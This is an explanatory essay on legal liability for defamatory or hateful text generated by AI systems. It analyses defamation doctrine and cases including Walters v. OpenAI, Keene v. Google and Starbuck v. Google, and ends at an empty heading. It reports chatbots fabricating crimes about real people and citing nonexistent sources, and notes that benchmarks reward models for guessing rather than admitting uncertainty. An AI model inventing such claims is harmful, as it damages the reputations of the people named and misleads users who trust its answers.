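# Who is legally liable for defamatory or hateful text written by AI systems?

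## What do defamation and hate speech law require of a speaker, and why does a machine fit them badly?

Defamation law lets a person recover compensation for a false statement that damages their reputation. Hate speech law restricts expression that attacks people, or stirs up hatred against them, for a trait such as race or religion. Legislators and judges designed both for human speakers, who choose their words and whose knowledge and purposes a court can examine. Since 2023, courts have also faced cases about text that no person chose. In June of that year, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that falsely linked him to embezzlement. Suits against Microsoft, Google and Meta followed. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, surveys several of them.

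### How a language model comes to write a falsehood

A large language model is a program that its developer trains on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one by sampling, and repeats the process on the lengthened text, without looking up any facts. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this kind of sampling can easily produce false accusations, and they found that popular models of the time would generate false statements about most people.

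A model writes fluent sentences because its training text repeats the patterns of a language millions of times, but a fact about a particular person may appear there once or never. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, minus some correction terms. Skill with language does not help with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, which this stage of training encourages. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. The people most at risk from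 invented facts are presumably those about whom little has been written, most of whom are private individuals.

Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know" more often. But of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores trains it to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program which answers from a fixed database, and otherwise returns "I don't know", makes no false statements at all. The two results are compatible because the proof counts an abstention as a mismatch. The developer still controls how often the system guesses, which matters to a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

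Many chatbots and search engines now use retrieval. Software searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. This reduces errors, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful, or combine true facts wrongly. Quinn Emanuel recounts that in *Battle v. Microsoft*, a Bing summary used the word "however" to join facts about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, to facts about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Retrieval also changes the legal analysis, because part of the answer may rest on words that an identifiable person wrote.

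### What the law requires of a speaker

American courts often take the elements of defamation from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from a digital rights group, lists four elements. Unpacked, they come to six things for the claimant to show:

1. The statement is about the claimant.
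2. It has a defamatory meaning: it would make others think less of the claimant.
3. It is a false statement of fact, not an opinion.
4. The defendant published it, which means communicating it to at least one person other than the claimant.
5. The defendant was at fault.
6. It caused harm, or is of a kind for which courts do not demand proof of harm.

In defamation law, a statement is published only when it reaches someone other than the person it is about. In The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, Lyrissa Lidsky, one of two law professors drafting the next Restatement, gives the example of someone who phones a person and calls them a criminal. The caller may cause real distress but has not defamed the person, because nobody else's opinion of them has changed.

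Defamation law uses three levels of fault: strict liability, negligence and actual malice. Under strict liability, the claimant need not prove fault, so even a careful publisher is liable for getting it wrong. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) defines the English tort in terms of false information that tends to damage a reputation in a reasonable person's eyes, without reference to the publisher's state of mind. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would take. Actual malice means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is; it does not mean spite. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials suing in the United States have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures. Private individuals must show at least negligence when the statement touches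 a matter of public concern. The burden of proving truth or falsity also varies. In disputes of purely private concern, many American states require the defendant to prove the statement true, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

Prosecutors, rather than private claimants, usually bring hate speech cases. Definitions differ by country, and the United States has no general hate speech offence, but most such offences require intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out the Model Penal Code's ranking of mental states, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts have a particular reason to require more than negligence when the crime consists of words. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the speaker was at least reckless about the message's threatening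 character. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that speakers unsure where the legal line runs would otherwise censor their lawful speech too.

A separate set of rules protects services that carry other people's words. In the United States the main one is Section 230, enacted in 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection stops where the service helped to create or develop the content, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. Under the European Union's hosting exemption, a service that stores a user's information is not liable for it unless the service knows the information is illegal and fails to act. Both rules are written for content that comes from someone other than the service. They fit a chatbot badly because,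 although its answer draws on a user's question and the writings of millions of people, none of those people wrote the harmful sentence.

### A dentist, a religious group and three possible defendants

Three parties are involved when an AI system writes defamatory or hateful text: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who offers it to the public or uses it in a product or service; and the prompter, whose question or instruction led to the output. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. The work can also be split among more companies. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe one company that trains a general model, a second that adapts it with further training and a third that sells access to the result. They argue that each company's duty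 should match its part in the work.

Suppose a health-information company runs a chatbot on a model it licenses from a developer. A user asks whether Dr. Vale is a good dentist. The answer is mostly helpful, but it falsely says she was convicted of insurance fraud in 2019, and the user cancels an appointment. Later, someone asks the chatbot about the history of a religious group, and the reply includes a paragraph abusing its members.

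Much of Dr. Vale's case is routine. The answer names her. Accusations of serious crime and of unfitness for a profession are plainly defamatory. *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, from The ALI Adviser, lists both among the spoken accusations that traditionally needed no proof of financial loss. Court records will show that the claim is false, and the cancelled appointment is a small but provable harm. However, the user might have known that chatbots invent things and not taken the sentence as fact, which is one ground on which Walters lost in 2025.

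Publication is less simple, because it has a mental element separate from fault about falsity. One reader is enough, so long as a court treats one of the companies as the speaker. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh's blog, the defendant must also have communicated the statement intentionally or negligently. Someone whose private note is unexpectedly found in a desk drawer has done neither. The health company certainly means to send answers to users, but it is less clear whether it meant to send this one. Robert Post, Lidsky's co-drafter, states the requirement strictly: "you cannot publish a defamation unless you actually know the content" of the message. Read literally, that would mean nobody at either company published the sentence about Dr. Vale, because nobody there had seen it. But Post is discussing libraries, bookstores and news vendors, which pass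 along what others have written, and his point applies much less well to a company whose own product composes the message. Volokh, as quoted in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), treats a company's errors as potentially defamatory whether a person made the mistake in writing the text or in building the technology that writes it.

The lack of a human author causes the most trouble when a court has to decide fault. Strict liability avoids the problem, since Dr. Vale would not have to prove anything about anyone's care or knowledge. If she must prove negligence, there is no reporter whose fact-checking the court can examine. Ayres and Balkin would have it examine the engineering instead: the choice of training text, the filters, the testing and the warnings. Foreseeability would still be a problem, because the draft Restatement's commentary rules out liability for falsity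 that a speaker could not reasonably have foreseen. A developer can foresee that its model will invent a conviction for somebody, but not that the person will be Dr. Vale, and the outcome may depend on which description the court adopts. If Dr. Vale is a public figure, say because she also hosts a television programme, she must prove actual malice, but nobody at either company had any belief about her when the model produced the answer. A notice from her would change that for later answers.

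A defamation claim over the abusive paragraph would fail no matter who wrote it, because the paragraph names no individual and much of it is insult, which can't be proved true or false. A statement about a group can sometimes defame its members, and the draft *Torts* restatement that the American Law Institute's members approved in 2026 has a separate section on this. But when the group is a large religious community, an individual believer ordinarily can't claim that the words were about them.

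The case for treating the paragraph as hate speech looks stronger, at least on its face, because the text attacks people for their religion. But many offences also require that the words reach the public, which a private chat may not do, and a prosecutor can't point to anyone who meant them. The user asked an innocent question, the developer may have spent heavily on preventing such output, and the deployer may never have tested for it. If the user had instead requested the abuse and posted it online, the prosecutor could point to the user's intent, and it would matter little that a machine wrote the text.

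### Whose mind matters?

Discussions of such cases tend to confuse whether the machine has a mental state, a question for philosophy and computer science, with whether the law requires anyone to have one. The latter is a question of legal doctrine, and the answer varies from rule to rule.

Gervais and Nay argue that the first question matters much less than people suppose. Courts have long found intent without knowing what a person actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted that he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable buyer to think he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing an employee's mental state to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. Gervais and Nay would extend this practice by treating some AI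 conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while placing responsibility on people and companies. Ayres and Balkin start from the opposite premise, that current AI systems have no human-like intentions, but reach a similar conclusion. They argue that courts should presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people behind it to objective standards of care. In their view, the *Counterman* concern about self-censorship does not apply to the program, because a program has no liberty to lose.

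To support the claim that AI systems act with something like purpose, Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while they broke its working environment. The agent never switched to a different goal. That is decent evidence of goal-directed behaviour on an assigned task, but it has little bearing on Dr. Vale's case, since nobody assigned the chatbot the goal of ruining her and nothing suggests that it pursued that goal. Research on uncertainty is more relevant. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models have usable internal signals of how likely their answers are to be right. Suppose the signal for the sentence about the conviction was very low. Legally, that would be better evidence of negligence than of "serious doubt", the phrase American courts use for recklessness, if the developer could have read the signal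 and had the system decline to answer.

A court cannot easily find the required state of mind in the company either. It can add up what employees knew only if each of them knew something, and no employee of either company knew anything about Dr. Vale. It can attribute an agent's state of mind to the company only if it first treats the model as an agent with a state of mind, whether as fact or as a legal fiction. A negligence claim does not raise this problem, because the claimant can point to what engineers and managers did or failed to do. Actual malice and criminal intent are harder to prove, because both require a mental state about the particular words, and no human had thought of or read those words before the user saw them.

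## When does chatbot text count as a statement of fact published to someone?

Under American law, a claimant must show, before fault matters, that a reasonable reader would have taken the output as a statement of fact and that someone other than the claimant received it. AI companies have contested both points, but have emphasized the first because their products carry warnings that the answers may be wrong.

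Courts read disputed words in context, as an ordinary reader would. In Georgia, the test is whether the words could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The wording goes back to *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), in which a federal appeals court threw out a verdict for a former Miss Wyoming over a magazine story because nobody could have read it as a report of real events. Its heroine could make people levitate. Under Georgia law, a claim also fails if none of the actual readers took the words as factual, even if someone else might have.

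### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. The only reader of the disputed text was his friend Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an advocacy group. On 3 May 2023, SAF sued Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, over an investigation of the group. Riehl already had SAF's press release and the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, but he wanted a summary.

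OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the chat logs to reconstruct what followed. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and it first replied that it could not retrieve documents. When Riehl entered the link again with no other text, ChatGPT gave a purported summary that described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer and chief financial officer. Riehl asked whether ChatGPT could read the link and pasted it a third time. ChatGPT replied that it could, and now named the defendant as Mark Walters. Walters had never held either post, and there was no such lawsuit. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT generated one. According to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition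 to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT eventually produced the complete text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. Under OpenAI's terms of use, he was supposed to check the accuracy of any output, and a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked for news reports of the case, ChatGPT gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, well before SAF filed the Ferguson complaint. He searched the web for the accusations and found nothing, and the case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. He then phoned Alan Gottlieb, SAF's head and the supposed claimant, who told him the story was invented. All this took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the accusation.

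The parties disputed whether Riehl had believed any of the output. OpenAI quoted his testimony that the summary was plainly "not accurate" and that he knew Walters had no role in SAF's finances. Walters quoted other parts, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had also consulted his business partner, who thought the accusations could be true. The two accounts seem compatible. Riehl knew that the text did not describe the Ferguson lawsuit, but he seems to have wondered whether it described another, real one. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user would have drawn that conclusion.

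OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the suit before either side gathered evidence, arguing that AI-generated content is by nature "probabilistic and not always factual". Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* explains that, by this reasoning, chatbot output could never really count as a statement of fact. That goes too far, because the legal test concerns what a reader would understand, and a reader sees a sentence on a screen, not the calculation behind it. Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia's Gwinnett County Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without giving reasons.

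On 19 May 2025, after the evidence was in, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when no important fact is genuinely in dispute. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Cason's first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that she relied on the reply about internet access, the cutoff date, OpenAI's general disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. She reasoned that a user with Riehl's experience and warnings would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", and that it could not defame Walters because Riehl himself did not believe it.

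The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invents things. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would then protect a developer. She also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice. Walters had objected that the embezzlement "controversy" did not exist until ChatGPT produced it, and that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by inventing a scandal. That objection seems good, but accepting it would not have changed the result, because the claim had already failed on ordinary negligence.

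The third ground was damages. Georgia law presumes harm when a written statement accuses someone of a crime, but Cason held that Walters had rebutted that presumption by testifying that he suffered none. Walters had also told friends about the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. Cason also ruled out punitive damages because Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Walters replied that a request would have been pointless because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not use a later conversation to retract what its software had generated in an earlier one.

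The part of the ruling about meaning is the most quoted and also the easiest to attack. On a motion for summary judgment, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the other side. Testimony that Riehl was "clearly suspecting" his friend is at least some evidence that he took the output as a possible fact. The phrase about verification is also odd, because people check an accusation when they understand it as a factual claim that may be true. They would not call the head of a foundation to check a claim they knew was impossible, such as that a beauty queen can make people levitate.

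Still, the case is a limited guide to others, partly because Walters would have lost anyway. Other courts need not follow a trial court's decision, and a later judge can adopt any one of Cason's grounds without the rest. The facts were also about as favourable to a defendant as they could be. The only reader knew the claimant, sat on the board of the organisation involved, had the real document and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. A stranger who asks about Dr. Vale has none of these advantages. Goldman, who thinks Walters should never have sued, draws only tentative lessons from the opinion. He also points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it.

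### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case lacks most of those unusual features. Keene went to prison on a drug conviction, worked there as an FBI informant and later became the subject of the television series "Black Bird". In 2025 he sued Google over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results. The case moved from an Illinois state court to the federal court in Chicago that September.

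Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from a site that follows AI litigation, sets out the allegations. In the last week of May 2025, Google's overviews stated that Keene was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained neither claim. The software may have confused him with Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving a life sentence, whom the FBI sent Keene to befriend in prison. Keene complained to Google twice that month and again in the summer. He says the company apologised privately and blamed an unknown error.

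Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that the overviews carried a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and were only starting points for research. In a reply brief of 12 January 2026, reported in Mealey's *Google* (2026), it argued that ordinary users who had seen the disclaimers would not believe that the overviews conveyed facts. This argument goes well beyond the ruling in *Walters*, because Cason had asked about a reader with Riehl's knowledge and the particular warnings he received, while Google's argument would cover every user of a search engine.

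In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. At this stage a judge must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, and according to Bot Mutiny, Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must therefore prove actual malice. The ruling leaves the disclaimer argument undecided. If Google shows that the notice was on the screen, the court will still have to decide whether it stops "is serving a life sentence" from counting as a statement of fact.

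Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. He dropped one exhibit, which he says the court had dismissed at Google's request, and added statements from 2026. He alleges that an overview on 15 June again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina, and that others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in late September. Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. These later descriptions support a weaker claim than the statements about murders, because American courts ignore small inaccuracies when the gist of a statement is true, and Keene does have a drug conviction. The life-sentence statement, allegedly repeated a year after he first complained, is much more damaging to Google. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million in damages on the complaint's first page, but appears to seek $250 million in a later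 paragraph.

### Can a general warning defeat a claim?

Companies that rely on disclaimers have a reasonable argument, because defamation law protects reputation, and a statement that nobody believes does not harm it. Courts have long considered cautionary language when they decide what words mean. OpenAI cited *Pace v. Baker-White*, in which phrases such as "we do not know" and "we believe" helped defeat a claim, and *Eros v. Mangrove Partners*, in which a publication disclaimed the accuracy of its information. OpenAI's expert testified that a developer cannot check the accuracy of each answer as the model generates it. But the user knows what the answer is for and how much checking it needs.

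*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the *Walters* ruling for the incentives it creates. It argues that companies will warn users and engineer their systems carefully if doing so protects them from liability, and that journalists will check chatbot answers if they remain liable for printing unchecked ones.

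Walters argued that the speakers in the cases OpenAI cited had offered opinions, predictions or advice, and that their hedges applied to the particular claim. A reader can tell, for example, that "the audit should prove fraud" is a prediction. ChatGPT's sentences about embezzlement contained no hedge, and the warning elsewhere on the screen was identical for every answer. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by saying it might not be true. *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), a Georgia Court of Appeals case about a character in a novel, supports his argument. The court held that the label "fiction" does not protect a book if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person. By the same reasoning, a general warning that ChatGPT may make mistakes seems unlikely to protect OpenAI.

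Putting the same warning under every answer also does little to help readers tell which answers are false. If 95 of every 100 answers are correct, a reader who knows this should still regard each one as about 95% likely to be true. The warning might discourage reliance if users often found errors, but products are improving. Eugene Volokh, in a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, argues that words can defame even when readers know there is a considerable risk of error. He quotes OpenAI's warning, in its documentation for GPT-4, that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users come to trust them.

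People can also act on a claim they only partly believe. The user who cancelled an appointment with Dr. Vale may have only suspected that she committed insurance fraud. If there are three other dentists in town, a 10% suspicion is reason enough to choose one of them. A disclaimer may be a fair way to divide risk between a company and its customer, but the loss here falls on Dr. Vale, who never agreed to any terms of use and had no chance to read the disclaimer.

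The comparison with newspapers is awkward for the companies. OpenAI told the Georgia court that the outcome would be the same for a newspaper, book or blog. That is plausible if the newspaper's only reader has the true document and knows the article is wrong, but not if the paper merely prints a general notice such as "our articles may contain errors". Readers already know that newspapers make mistakes, and many papers print corrections, yet courts still treat news reports as statements of fact. Such a notice would not free a paper to call a dentist a fraudster. American law generally doesn't excuse someone who repeats a rumour merely because they call it a rumour.

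The best way to distinguish a newspaper from a chatbot is by what readers expect of the process behind the text. A newspaper implicitly promises that somebody checked the story, even if it prints a notice about errors. Readers who see a chatbot's warning and know something about the technology may conclude that nobody checked. On this view, ChatGPT's output is more like an anonymous tip, which a sensible person treats as a lead. The argument had some force for the ChatGPT of 2023, which could not look anything up. It is much weaker for a product that searches the web and cites its sources. When such a product writes "according to Wikipedia", readers understand that a Wikipedia page exists and makes the claim, and a small notice about mistakes does not obviously change that. A Munich court has held Google liable for false claims in an AI Overview even though users can often check them, PC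 Gamer reports.

*Battle v. Microsoft* shows another weakness in the advice to verify. The Bing summary that merged the educator with the terrorist used true facts about each man. A reader who checked it quickly would have found good sources for both sets of facts and missed the false suggestion that the two men were one person. No court has ruled on whether Microsoft's warnings would have mattered, because in 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure that many companies require in their terms of service.

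Two holdings in *Walters* are also in tension. Cason accepted that a general warning could keep a particular sentence from being read as fact. But when Walters argued that the same warnings proved OpenAI knew its product spread falsehoods, Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false. Each holding has some support in precedent, but together they let a company use its general knowledge of error as a defence while preventing the claimant from using it as proof. If courts accept both holdings for every product with an on-screen notice, this whole category of lawsuit is moot, according to Goldman's blog.

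A more moderate rule would treat a general warning as one piece of context, with more weight when it is specific and when the reader had independent reasons for doubt. The warning could also be evidence of reasonable care. This rule would preserve the result in *Walters* and send most cases like Keene's to a jury.

### Proving that somebody else read it

A claimant has no case yet if nobody else has seen the chatbot's answer, but Riehl had seen the one about Walters. OpenAI argued early on, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, that ChatGPT's output was not publication at all, but it did not seek summary judgment on that ground.

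Other claimants have difficulty proving that the text reached anyone else. Because models pick words by sampling, a screenshot of one answer does not prove that another user got the same one. The day after the original conversation, Riehl and Walters both entered Riehl's prompts again, word for word, and neither could reproduce the accusation. A claimant may therefore have to find individual readers, rather than relying on a purchased copy and circulation figures as they could against a newspaper.

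Publication is somewhat easier to prove for search summaries, because many people search for the same name. Keene alleges that the statements were accessible to tens of millions of users daily. That figure describes the audience Google could reach, not the number of people who looked him up. His complaint is more useful where it names people who he says saw the same or similar results. A claimant does not need to allege much at the pleading stage. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), found publication adequately alleged partly because two people had approached the claimant about what Google's AI had told them, and noted that his complaint did not discuss any disclaimer. At trial, the company will often hold the better evidence. The record in *Walters* included logs of Riehl's conversations, and comparable logs could show how many people asked about Keene and what each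 of them read.

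## Whose state of mind counts in an American defamation case?

A claimant who can prove that somebody read a chatbot's false statement as fact must still prove fault. The degree of fault required depends mainly on whether the claimant is a public or a private figure, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). Both cases concerned printed statements that people at the publisher had handled before publication.

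### The rules from Sullivan and Gertz

In 1960 the *New York Times* ran a full-page advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that contained several errors about how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that people who argue about public affairs will inevitably make mistakes, and will keep quiet about officials if every mistake can ruin them. Sullivan therefore had to prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Carelessness does not meet this test. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it in fact had serious doubts about the truth.

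Justice Clarence Thomas and others oppose the rule. It survived another challenge in mid-2026, when the Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN, according to *actual malice*, Techdirt's collection of posts on the subject.

Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, falsely called him a Communist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that Gertz was a private figure and did not have to prove actual malice. States may choose their own standard for private claimants in such cases, so long as they require some fault. The Court treated public figures differently because they can usually answer a falsehood in the media and because most of them sought attention. Someone prominent on a single issue is a public figure for that issue only.

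*Gertz* also limits the damages available to a private claimant who proves only negligence on a matter of public concern. The claimant can't collect punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of harm, and must prove actual injury, which includes distress and lost standing as well as lost income.

The argument about answering back fits chatbots poorly. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Judge Cason counted Mark Walters's large radio audience as a way to counter the harm. But only one person had read the accusation against him, and denying it on the air would have introduced it to thousands of listeners. The argument works better when many people see a falsehood at once, as they may with a search summary.

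### Tracing malice to a person

In *Sullivan*, the Court also decided whose state of mind counts when the defendant is a company. The *Times* had news stories in its files that contradicted the advertisement, and nobody had checked them. The Court held that the files did not show the newspaper knew of the errors, because knowledge had to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. As Judge Meghan Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google*, a claimant must ultimately prove that those individuals, and not just the organisation in general, acted with actual malice.

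This rule blocks the argument that a company knew an AI-written statement was false because it had a true account somewhere on its servers. Such a document is much like a true story in the *Times*'s files. A model may have been trained on accurate biographies of the person it defames, and Google's search index presumably contained the Wikipedia article that, James Keene says, contradicted Google's overview about him.

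It is also hard to say who the responsible people are. At a newspaper they are the editors who approved the story, but nobody approves a chatbot's answer. Engineers trained the model, managers decided to release it, and other staff handle complaints. Each knows something different, and each can say that the sentence was somebody else's job. If courts require a person who knew the sentence was false before it went out, public figures will almost never win, however badly the system works. If courts accept anyone at the company who had heard of a problem, they defeat the rule's purpose, which is to punish only those who published knowingly or recklessly. Under a sensible reading between these two, courts would ask what the people with the power to stop the output knew about outputs of that kind.

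Claimants can try to supply the missing knowledge with evidence of notice, of recklessness in design and testing, or of deliberate bias.

Notice is the most promising route because a chatbot keeps publishing. A newspaper edition has usually gone out by the time a complaint arrives, so the complaint does not prove what the editor knew at publication. A chatbot composes its answer again for each user, so every repetition after a notice is a new publication by a company that has been told the statement is false. However, courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that an editor knew a story was false, since editors receive denials constantly, often from people who dislike true stories. A notice with court records attached is much stronger than an angry post. The notice also has to match the later falsehood in some way, but a model that samples its words may produce a different accusation each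 time.

A claimant who relies on evidence about design and testing must connect the company's general doubts about its system to the particular answer at issue. Suppose a company's tests show that one answer in a thousand about real people is false. The company knows it will defame somebody, but it has little reason to doubt any given answer. If the tests instead show that six in ten answers about the criminal records of little-known people are false, the company should expect the next such answer to be wrong, and releasing the product without a filter for those questions looks reckless. Because a company may find such a problem only by sorting its test results by type of question, it has a reason not to look. That is also risky, since the Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of actual malice. A private claimant has less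 to prove, because evidence that a reasonable company would have tested or filtered the system better is enough for negligence. Some scholars would apply similar objective standards to everyone.

An engineer who deliberately trained a system to disparage a particular politician would have the required state of mind, even without foreseeing the exact words. But intent would be hard to prove, because a model can learn to disparage someone from its training text without anybody at the company wanting it to, and the output may look the same either way. A plaintiff would need instructions, emails, training records or testimony to show that the bias was deliberate.

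### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In April 2025 he sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August without a ruling that later courts could follow, and Starbuck went on to advise Meta on bias in AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware's Superior Court.

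His dispute with Google began much earlier. Starbuck (2025), in *Complaint*, says that in December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles that did not exist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard, contacted him the same day and asked for details. He posted again in February 2024, and a senior director on the Bard team then began following his account. Two days after the February post, Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

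Starbuck is suing Google over 22 outputs from its newer AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He does not seek damages for Bard's statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard. The outputs included false reports that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had been accused of raping a minor, and that he had been convicted of violating a restraining order. Four placed him at the Capitol attack, and the last stated that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of this is true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that a Google spokesman said publicly that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

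Two letters from Starbuck had also reached Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August. Both came before any of the 22 outputs, the second by only two days.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, but her ruling was narrower than the headlines suggested. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed on the facts alleged. Federal courts require more than possibility, though less than probability. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion of the case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, covers Delaware's "unusually permissive pleading rules". Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on whether it can.

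On publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs or how. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name anyone yet. Starbuck had alleged that two people approached him about Google's answers, that his children and colleagues saw the statements, and that Google's AI had given 2,843,917 as the number of people who received falsehoods about him. His lawyer acknowledged in court that the two people would later have to be named and questioned, and that this was "probably our problem at that stage". Google cited *Walters*, but Adams replied that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, and that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

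Google argued that its warnings stopped any reasonable reader from trusting the answers and also disproved malice. Adams rejected both arguments for now because she could not tell what warning, if any, the people who read about Starbuck had seen. She also noted that Google had found no precedent on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

Her analysis of malice relied mainly on the letters, which she had not read because neither side had filed them. She reasoned that the letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people might have failed to act when they could have. Google argued that its lawyers do not run its AI, but Adams was not prepared to assume that the legal department had no responsibility, because managing such tools is "certainly a team effort" and hardly any court has applied the "brought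 home" rule to AI. She also gave some weight to the old posts on X, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini, the product family behind the later outputs.

Starbuck will find this much harder to prove at trial. Letters written before 14 August can have identified the same statements only if Google's tools had already produced them, and the letters probably couldn't have warned about the shooting story of 17 October unless it was already circulating. He will probably have to argue that knowing about a pattern is enough. That argument might succeed, because an editor who learns that a columnist has accused one senator of five invented crimes has good reason for serious doubt about the sixth column, even if the editor prints it unread.

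Adams also accepted that invented sources can support an inference of malice, but the precedents for this apply poorly to language models. An invented source is strong evidence against reporters because they know they made it up. When a language model generates a link to an article that does not exist, the link shows that the software is unreliable, but not that anyone at Google knew the link was fake.

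### The chatbot's "admission"

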